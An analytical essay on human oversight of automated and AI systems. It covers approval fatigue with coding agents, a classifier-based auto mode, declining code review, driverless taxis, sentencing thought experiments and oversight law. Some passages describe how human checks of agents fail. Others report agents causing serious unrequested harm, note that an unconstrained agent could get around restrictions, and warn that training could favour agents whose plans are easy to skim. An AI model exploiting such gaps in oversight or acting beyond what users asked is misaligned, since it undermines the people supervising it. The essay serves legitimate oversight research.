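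People also pay less attention when they have too much to check. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and used the term "approval fatigue" for people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. Most requests are probably for safe commands, so some of those approvals reflect good judgment. But a quarter of interactive sessions now start with the permission checks switched off.

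The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it's dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. Users seem to consider one decision about a whole task more carefully than dozens of small ones.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging. The company reached its target after ten months, by which time AI tools had written about 90% of pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown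 only 1.5 times.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying those shares to the growth in volume gives rough totals:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
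| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but nine times as many changes went through without a person looking at them. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain, so damage could appear later. It may also be that much of the old reviewing caught little, and that the company lost nothing important by dropping it.

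Other data suggest that reviewers have more code than they have time to review, rather than being especially lenient towards AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request. People reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those from people. He et al. likewise found that AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones.

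### Why Google stopped asking passengers to take over

In the early 2010s, Google's self-driving project, now called Waymo, let employees try cars that drove themselves on highways. The employees had to watch the road and be ready to take over. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had filmed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. He said it was hard for them to take over because they no longer knew what was happening around them. The company abandoned the design and concentrated on cars that passengers never have to drive.

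A car at 90 km/h covers 25 metres a second, so it travels 250 metres while a passenger takes ten seconds to wake up and understand the situation. Her promise to pay attention doesn't help much if she has no reason to keep it during the drive.

This was a company's account of an internal trial, and readers can't tell from it how often such passengers would have crashed. Other carmakers drew a different conclusion and sold systems that drivers have to supervise. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) discusses one of them, Tesla's Autopilot, in light of Bainbridge's argument.

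### Keep people active or take them out

This suggests that partial automation is unstable. As the system improves, the person watching it contributes less, although her wages stay the same and others may assume she is catching the errors. Designers should therefore either give people a continuous part in the work or stop relying on them.

The argument is convincing when a person must notice a failure unprompted and correct it within seconds, but much partial automation doesn't require anyone to stay alert while nothing happens. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, a radiologist still read every mammogram. Under deferral, the program refers doubtful cases to a doctor, who can take as long as she needs. She may even get more practice at difficult cases, though she sees fewer ordinary ones to compare them with.

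Bainbridge distinguished between processes by how fast they fail. An operator with several minutes can work out what is wrong. If there are only a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

Removing people also requires a replacement, since a person who refuses 14% of dangerous commands is better than no check. Anthropic's replacement is auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier approves or blocks Claude's actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, including 800 that the testers had approved. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers had refused only 6, so adding the human check would have stopped about 5% of the classifier's misses.

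Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic ran this research to support a change to its product, and the company benefits when agents can work for hours without interruption. It made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

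*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) classified 50 published recipes for letting coding agents work without step-by-step instructions. Thirty-five relied mainly on fixed checks, such as tests and rules, and only one on a person's approval. People who publish such recipes presumably like automation, so the collection is a poor guide to what most companies do.

Some evidence also suggests that people can learn to supervise from a distance. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned where to look, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many errors they caught, and the testers' results are a reason for caution.

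### Repairing oversight

Mitchell and colleagues accept that supervising a system wears people down ("oversight degrades the overseer"). But they reject the choice between keeping people constantly active and removing them, because they think developers and employers can repair oversight. They consider this urgent because companies often train AI models on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents whose plans are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder. They present this loop as a risk and don't measure it.

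Their remedies differ greatly in how much evidence supports them.

A reviewer can record her own answer before she sees the system's. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that designs that make people think before accepting an answer can reduce overreliance, though users may like them less. The knee study suggests another drawback, because the doctors also kept most of their wrong diagnoses when the AI was right. Recording an answer first may therefore work best when the system isn't much better than the reviewer.

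An employer can test a reviewer by planting known errors in the system's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage, and researchers have tested how well the results measure screeners' performance. Anthropic's experiment used the same idea. It takes many planted errors to assess one person, because a reviewer who catches 8 out of 10 could have a long-run catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, since operators would stop trusting the computer. Telling reviewers about each planted error straight afterwards should reduce that risk.

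Reviewers can rotate between tasks, share long shifts and take breaks before they tire. Support for this includes research on rest and vigilance and on boredom among people who supervise unmanned vehicles. Aviation already limits pilots' hours.

Bainbridge suggested that operators practise by controlling the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or by using a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. They report no trial of whether this would prevent a fall like the one in Poland, though it would be fairly easy to test there.

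**Separating the overseer from those who gain by approval** is also an untested proposal, but He and colleagues' study shows the problem it addresses. The company in the study set its engineers a target for merged pull requests, and careful review slows merging.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose measures, such as tracking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. Nobody has yet shown that these measures detect failing oversight. The researchers concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on the measures without reviewing any better. They recommend combining several remedies, but don't test a combination.

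Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The interruptions by experienced users suggest that some adaptation does happen.

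Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The reply is that these help, but a tired reviewer won't read them, and a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives this reply some support, since it found that explanations made no significant difference to synergy.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers train AI systems to behave as people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, that laws require oversight now, and that training on people's preferences is only as good as their judgment. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects perfect agents, but it is less effective against Anthropic's results, because a classifier doesn't have to be perfect to replace a reviewer who misses 86% of dangerous commands.

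The testers had none of these remedies, so the experiment can't show that oversight is impossible to fix. It does suggest that, when a classifier is already in use, a better test of a remedy is whether people catch a larger share of the classifier's misses. In the experiment, they caught 6 out of 116.

The remedies also cost money, which matters most when errors are rare. If one phone in 10,000 has an error and the inspector catches 14% of them, each catch costs the factory about $21,000. If planted errors and regular practice raised her rate to 80%, each catch would cost $3,750, plus the cost of the remedies. Neither amount is worth paying to catch a scratch that loses the factory $5, but either could be worth paying where a missed error kills someone.

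## Reasons to keep a person in charge permanently

If a person stays in a process only to catch errors, her employer has no reason to keep her once something else catches more of them. Some people would keep her anyway. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It’s an Ethical Position*, an article based on interviews with two of the university's researchers, treats keeping a human in the loop as a moral commitment about responsibility and rejects removing her as the technology improves. One of the researchers, the neuroradiologist Benjamin Kwan, studies language models that summarise evaluations of trainee doctors. He would welcome a program's input on the committees that decide whether trainees progress, but he doesn't think it should ever replace their members.

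To test this view, suppose a country has a sentencing program that errs half as often as its judges. No test like a biopsy can show whether a sentence was right, so a panel of senior judges with unlimited time reviews a large sample. For every 1,000 sentences, the panel finds 100 clearly unjust when ordinary judges set them and 50 when the program does. The program is also no worse than the judges for any group of defendants. Keeping the judges therefore means 50 more unjust sentences per 1,000.

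Letting judges overrule the program might not help. If a judge's errors are independent of the program's, only the judge would be right in 45 of every 1,000 cases, and only the program would be right in 95. Overruling would reduce errors only if her rate of overruling were more than twice as high in the first group as in the second.

### Someone has to answer for the sentence

The argument from accountability goes like this:

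1. When the state punishes someone, somebody has to answer for it, which means explaining the sentence and facing the consequences if it was unjust.
2. A program can't do this, because nobody can dismiss it, shame it or put it on trial.
3. So a person has to decide each sentence.

Both premises are reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can answer for a program without making its decisions. If a minister adopts the sentencing program, knows its error rate and can withdraw it, she can defend its sentences in parliament and lose her job over them.

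In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control of autonomous weapons, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies them to other systems. "Tracking" means that the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons. "Tracing" means that someone can trace that behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. Neither condition requires a person to approve each case. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, met neither condition. The system's behaviour did not reflect the constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible when it denied someone rations.

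Requiring a judge to sign every sentence a program recommends could make it less clear who is responsible. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The person overseeing a system must have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to see when and how to use that power, control over her own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. According to the paper, anyone who meets the first three is morally responsible for the result. A judge who signs sixty of the program's sentences a day has the power to change them, but she probably has no way to pick out the three or so unjust ones, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for those.

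Accountability is therefore still necessary in the thought experiment, but it falls on the people who adopt and run the program. The country should name them in advance. Otherwise the minister could blame the engineers, and the engineers could blame the court records they used to train the program.

### Reasons and a hearing

The state owes the people it punishes reasons as well as someone to hold responsible, and they should be able to dispute those reasons. A dispute is pointless unless whoever hears it can consider facts or arguments that the original decision left out and change the sentence because of them. If only people can do this reliably, a person has to hear appeals.

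The case for permanently keeping human judges is weak where it assumes that only people can respond to a defendant, handle unusual facts and hear appeals. A language model can already read a defendant's letter and respond to its points, and a program that made half as many errors as judges would presumably handle unusual facts quite well. If another program heard appeals better than judges did, the defendant would need some other reason to insist on a person.

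Ben Green (2021) objects in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a right to human review after the decision relies on the people harmed to ask for it, and many lack the knowledge or money to do so. Even those who succeed may wait a long time for a remedy. This is a good reason to provide lawyers and, where possible, to hear appeals before a sentence starts.

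A right of appeal to a person need not reduce accuracy much, though. Suppose that 25 of the program's 50 unjust sentences are too harsh. Twenty of those defendants appeal, and so do 80 defendants whose sentences were just. If the judge corrects 16 of the 20 and wrongly reduces 8 of the 80, the number of unjust sentences falls from 50 to 42. If she wrongly reduces 20 of the 80, it rises to 54, still far below the 100 that judges would produce by themselves. The country can therefore give every defendant a human hearing on request, even if it isn't sure that judges would handle appeals better than a program.

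The reasons given to a defendant also have to be the ones that led to the sentence. Green cites an experiment in which people trusted an algorithm's recommendations more when they were given explanations, even though the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. A defendant can't use an explanation like that to dispute the actual basis for the sentence.

### Killing and punishing

Some people object to machines making certain decisions at all, however well they make them:

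1. Killing or imprisoning someone is so serious that it is permissible only if whoever decides on it understands what it means for that person.
2. A program has no such understanding. It turns the person into data and calculates a result.
3. So a program wrongs the people it condemns, even when a judge would have given them the same sentence.

Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and saw its decisions as less fair than a person's. These feelings deserve some weight, but they don't prove the second premise. They might also change if defendants learned how often judges were wrong.

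The 50 extra people with unjust sentences are a problem for this argument. Locking someone up for two years longer than she deserves also offends her dignity, and knowing that a human made the decision may not console her. In practice, a judge who gets through forty cases in a morning may also know little more about each defendant than the program does.

A defender could reply that dignity isn't something to trade against error rates. If so, this is the only argument here that would still require a judge for every sentence in the thought experiment. It becomes hard to accept as more people receive unjust sentences because of it. If judges handed down one more unjust sentence per 1,000 than the program, many people would probably keep the judges. If they handed down 50 more, the case for letting the program decide and having a judge deliver the sentence and hear objections seems stronger.

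The case for requiring a person's decision before each use of lethal force would remain fairly strong even if machines could respect human dignity perfectly well. An army can rarely establish afterwards whether everyone it killed was a lawful target, so it would struggle to show that a weapon errs half as often as soldiers do. People killed by mistake also can't appeal the decision. Finally, soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which limits what a government can do with an army, and replacing them with machines built to obey would remove that limit.

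### The power to change course

The argument from retained control starts from the possibility that everybody is wrong about the sentencing program. The senior judges might have missed a fault in it, or the next generation might think its sentences for drug offences are cruel. People can correct it only if they have the authority to overrule or withdraw it and enough skilled judges to take over. They tend to lose that authority and skill if they never use them, so they should keep both permanently.

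People also have to keep making choices about values. Ali Etemad, the other researcher in the Queen's University article, says his group proved that some training methods make a model more biased than others, even with the same data and the same model. He adds that one way to make a system fairer is to worsen its performance for the group it serves best, which hardly anyone wants. Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness, and may want to change that decision later. But these choices apply to the whole system, and a judge who approves sentences one at a time has no chance to make them.

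People should keep the power to change a sentencing program that works well, even though a government could use that power to give its opponents longer sentences. That risk is a reason to divide the power, for example by requiring both parliament and the courts to approve changes. Without the power to change the program, nobody could undo the damage if someone tampered with it.

Keeping judges in practice would lead to more unjust sentences. If judges sentenced a random tenth of defendants, those 100 people in every 1,000 would receive about 10 unjust sentences instead of 5. In return, the country would keep a supply of working judges and could continue comparing them with the program. Defendants assigned to a judge could complain that a lottery had doubled their risk of an unjust sentence. Letting people volunteer for a judge would address that complaint, but volunteers might differ from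 other defendants, which would weaken the comparison.

### Fully autonomous agents

The argument from control is central to the case that Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make about AI agents. They rank systems by how much of the work a model controls:

| Type of system | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
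| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to enter into it |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything above, and it writes and runs new code |

The paper's text defines full autonomy more narrowly than its table does, as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Claude Code writes and runs code, so it would belong in the last row of the table, but it wouldn't meet the narrower definition as long as permission checks and other limits hold. The paper's position is plausible only under the narrower definition, because the broader one would rule out tools that many programmers already use.

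Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and product marketing, then considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, fairness and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can be more helpful and save more time, but many risks grow too. Developers control what code the first four types of system can use, so they can, for instance, stop an agent from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code without limits may get around that restriction. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that people should use semi-autonomous systems instead.

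This is a reasoned judgment about the direction of the risks. They didn't measure how much risk the last step adds, or how much a well-sealed environment would remove. They also respond to people who want full autonomy because it could teach us about human intelligence, make up for human irrationality or help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They say even an artificial general intelligence should remain under some human control. None of those benefits obviously requires a system that its developers can't stop.

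In 1980, American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the warning systems and discovered the error. The incident shows why somebody should be able to stop a process with an irreversible result, though one averted disaster can't show that people generally do better than machines.

Their position doesn't rule out the sentencing program, because a system can have enormous power over people's lives without being autonomous in their sense. The program reads a file, produces a sentence and writes no code, so it sits near the top of the table even if no judge ever looks at its decisions.

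### What the law requires

Existing rules differ in whether they want a person to make every decision, hear appeals or simply be able to step in.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The default is therefore to involve a person in every such decision. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the affected person has consented to, but in both cases that person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the article harder to avoid by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on the score.

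Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mostly requires that people be able to intervene in high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's summary, they must be able to monitor a system, interpret its output and override it, and they must be aware of the danger of relying on it too much. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

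These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

In September 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone, so employers there must involve a person in every dismissal. How well the ban protects workers will depend on whether that person has the time and information to disagree with the system.

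Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, but they have not agreed on binding rules. The talks require consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, and the treaty's expert group has until a review conference in late 2026 to propose the elements of an agreement. The group's drafts have called for human judgment and control suited to the context. This is much less clear than the ban Human Rights Watch wants, because it could mean a person who approves every strike or only one who limits where, when and against what a weapon may fire.

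Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers every such decision, but it is a political statement, and neither country has to let anyone verify its compliance. It also leaves open how far leaders may rely on AI for the warnings behind that decision. A president with five minutes to respond to a program's report of 2,000 missiles would formally be in control, but would have little time to check the report.

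### When the person can't do what the rule assumes

Green thinks rules like these can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but most of the research he reviews suggests that they can't, as does the evidence on tired and inattentive supervisors.

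A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by adding someone who approves whatever the algorithm recommends. Giving that person discretion makes their role more than a formality, but people often use discretion badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges have frequently overridden algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the documents defines meaningful involvement precisely. They suggest that the person should understand the algorithm and avoid depending on it, but explanations can increase misplaced trust, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

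Green argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless because it makes bad algorithms acceptable. An agency that couldn't otherwise defend an inaccurate or biased algorithm can satisfy critics by promising that a person will check the results. It then adopts the algorithm with its errors uncorrected.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk, when sentencing. The court was worried about errors, bias and the defendant's right to due process. It allowed COMPAS as long as judges used their discretion and received a written list of concerns about the tool. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out a contradiction in this reasoning. If the scores never change a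 sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they do, the court's concerns still apply. He thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough for sentencing at all.

Oversight can also shift blame from the people who chose a system to the person who operates it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and, indirectly, the people behind it.

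Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the plant's managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

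Elish doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong, and she is writing about public blame rather than legal liability. She also describes a case in which the blame fell on software instead of the operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Operators seem most at risk of unfair blame when they can see that something is wrong but lack the information or authority to fix it.

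If judges had to sign the sentencing program's sentences, they would have to answer for decisions they had little influence on. This is the main danger of the argument from accountability, because a rule meant to ensure that somebody answers for a decision can place responsibility on the person who influenced it least.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to language. By analogy with greenwashing, it uses "humanwashing" for talk of a human in the loop that makes a system sound safe without disclosing what the person does. The phrase "human in the loop" suits a remotely controlled robot, because information goes from its sensors to a person and her commands go back to its motors. It describes an office decision poorly, because information arrives from many places and the decision doesn't normally go back to them. "In the loop" can also mean only that colleagues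 keep someone informed, so a company can truthfully use the phrase about a person who never changes anything.

The law can encourage humanwashing. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, later withdrawn, that would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. Wilson and colleagues note that this gave companies a reason to say that a person was involved in theirs. They suggest asking whether the person is involved while the system learns or when it makes decisions, what effect she is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of that effect. They don't measure how common humanwashing is. They also infer from the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that better models may lead to worse outcomes. That inference goes too far, because a person and a system together can do worse than the system alone and still improve when the system does.

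### Green's alternative and the replies

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual operator to the institution. Before a government agency used an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, he would prohibit outright. For the others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

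| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

Where people remain mainly in charge, the agency could add an algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions. The agency would test any proposed oversight first on members of the public and then on the officials who would do the job, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments may not use it until the council has discussed their reports in public and voted.

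Under Green's table, sentencing would stay mainly with judges, even with the improved program, because weighing conflicting aims in an individual case takes discretion. He doubts that people can supervise algorithms well but still trusts them to make many decisions themselves. This default is open to challenge because agencies would have to prove that an algorithm improves on judges, who have never had to pass such a test. In the thought experiment, judges would hand down 50 avoidable unjust sentences for every 1,000 cases decided while the agency gathered its evidence. Green could fairly answer that real sentencing programs aren't guaranteed to halve errors, and that a country would need the tests to find out whether they do.

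Sterz and colleagues accept much of Green's evidence but consider the overall record mixed. Human operators have caught machines' errors in some studies, and researchers are learning what helps operators do so. One promising method is conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. If the set has one answer, the system's answer is used, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people who chose from the set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer. But a person limited to the set can't give an answer outside it, even if she knows a decisive fact that the system lacks.

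Green would allow oversight that had passed a test, which narrows the disagreement. But his proposal covers only governments and leaves out private employers and lenders. A council that answers to voters might also approve a system that treats an unpopular minority harshly. A list of prohibited uses helps only if it includes the right ones, so courts would still need the power to strike a system down.

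Most of Green's evidence is about whether people improve an algorithm's decisions. The right to a hearing doesn't depend on that, but the judge must be able to change a sentence for a good reason. A legislature can check whether she has the full file, enough time and the authority to disagree, and it can publish how often appeals succeed. The hearings would be a formality if almost no appeals succeeded while the senior panel kept finding unjust sentences among the cases she had upheld.

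## The case for full autonomy in the long run

The psychologist Licklider (1960), one of the earliest advocates of partnership between people and computers, expected it to be temporary. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he hoped that the two would come to depend on each other like a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, and computers would do the routine work in between. When he recorded his own working hours, he found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, for instance by finding information or plotting graphs.

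Licklider nevertheless called the partnership "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems", because machines might eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone could not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. If the partnership took five years to develop, people would have 15 years to use it. Licklider allowed that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", and the partnership has now lasted 46 years beyond 1980.

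### Four arguments for removing the person

| Argument | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The system makes fewer serious errors alone than with a person who can overrule it | People shouldn't suffer errors that someone could easily have avoided | The system should decide alone |
| Speed | Some decisions are useless if they wait for a person | The system's quick decision is better than none | The system should decide alone |
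| Scale | There are more cases than experts can examine | The system's decision is better than leaving a case unexamined | The system should decide the cases that experts can't reach |
| Competition | Organisations that remove people work faster or more cheaply | Customers and investors reward speed and low cost | Organisations that keep people will lose to those that don't |

The accuracy argument has the most moral force. In the earlier example of a system that is right 99% of the time, a person with the power to overrule it added 18 errors per 1,000 cases. If one such error in ten kills somebody, keeping her in the loop causes nearly two more deaths per 1,000 cases. The meta-analyses of human-AI pairs suggest that adding a person often makes results worse once the system is better than she is, and under the stopping rule she would be removed slightly before then. But the first premise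 compares the system alone with the system and a person together, so showing that the system beats people working alone isn't enough to support it.

The speed argument is hard to dispute for decisions that take less than a second. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the typical delay between its driverless taxis and its staff abroad as 250 milliseconds each way. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres during the round trip, not counting the time a person needs to think. Speed can also multiply the damage from a bad system. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes.

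The scale argument applies wherever experts are scarce. King led the development of Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to test them. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he imagines thousands of AI scientists working together on a single problem and studying systems too complicated for people to investigate unaided. He also warns that such machines could automate error. The second premise can fail because a system's decisions often create work for experts. If a program screens 100,000 people whom no doctor had time to see and wrongly flags 5,000 of them, doctors have to find time to see those 5,000.

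The competition argument is a prediction about what organisations will do, not a reason they should do it. Suppose two lenders could each save $2 million a year by dismissing their loan reviewers, who prevent $5 million a year in losses to each lender's borrowers. If one dismisses its reviewers and cuts its prices, the other may have to follow. Even if both pass on all their savings, each lender's borrowers end up $3 million a year worse off. That would be a reason to require reviewers by law. The prediction could also be wrong, since legal limits may keep a person in the process and some customers will pay for one.

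### Driverless taxis and the accuracy argument

Driverless taxis are probably the best test of the accuracy argument so far, because crashes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed study of this kind that Waymo lists, covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver through January 2025. The human benchmark came from police-reported crashes and mileage for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

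Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes that caused any reported injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

Waymo has since published its own figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, using the same methods. The totals in the last row are calculated from the percentages it reports.

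| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| All types, including those not listed | about 1,024 | about 183 |

Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about 3 compared with the benchmark's 58. With so few cases, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report. Deaths alone are too rare to compare, since at the American average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about three over this distance.

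The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed, and crashes into a Waymo that was properly parked. Police data on human drivers have the same gaps. The researchers raised the human benchmark to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

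The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a sober driver who is watching the road. If impaired and distracted drivers covered 10% of the miles and had half the injury crashes, everyone else would crash at 56% of the average rate. Waymo's cars, at 18% of the average, would still crash about two-thirds less often than those drivers.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every driverless operator that files crash reports with the federal government. Without mileage data, it can't measure how often the cars crash, but it can compare their mix of crash types with that of human drivers. It finds that its results agree in direction with Waymo's. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, their share of the total should shrink. In Waymo's figures, they make up about 8% of injury crashes, compared with 39% for human drivers.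 The paper also mentions a 2024 study of insurance claims that found substantial reductions.

These results make a strong case for letting Waymo's cars replace average human drivers on these streets. The benchmark implies that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same miles. The studies compare the cars only with ordinary human driving, so they don't show whether the cars would be safer still with a person at the wheel who could take over. That would depend on how attentive the person was, and Waymo dropped that design after its employees napped at the wheel.

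### What remote staff still do

People still help driverless taxis remotely. A Waymo car can send a question to a remote assistant when it's unclear how to proceed. According to Waymo, assistants don't watch the cars continuously, and the driving system can reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car.

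The taxis sometimes defer to remote staff, so they don't quite meet the definition of full automation. It is unclear how far they fall short. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a 2026 investigation in which all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars.

Waymo's staffing limits how much human help the average ride can get. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which gave over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 705,600 minutes a week, so they could spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average ride.

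Licklider expected people to handle situations too unlikely for anyone to have programmed for, and warned that the combined probability of such situations is often too large to neglect. If there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation and each occurs on one ride in a million, about one ride in 100 will include one. At 400,000 rides a week, that is about 4,000 rides on which a car might need advice.

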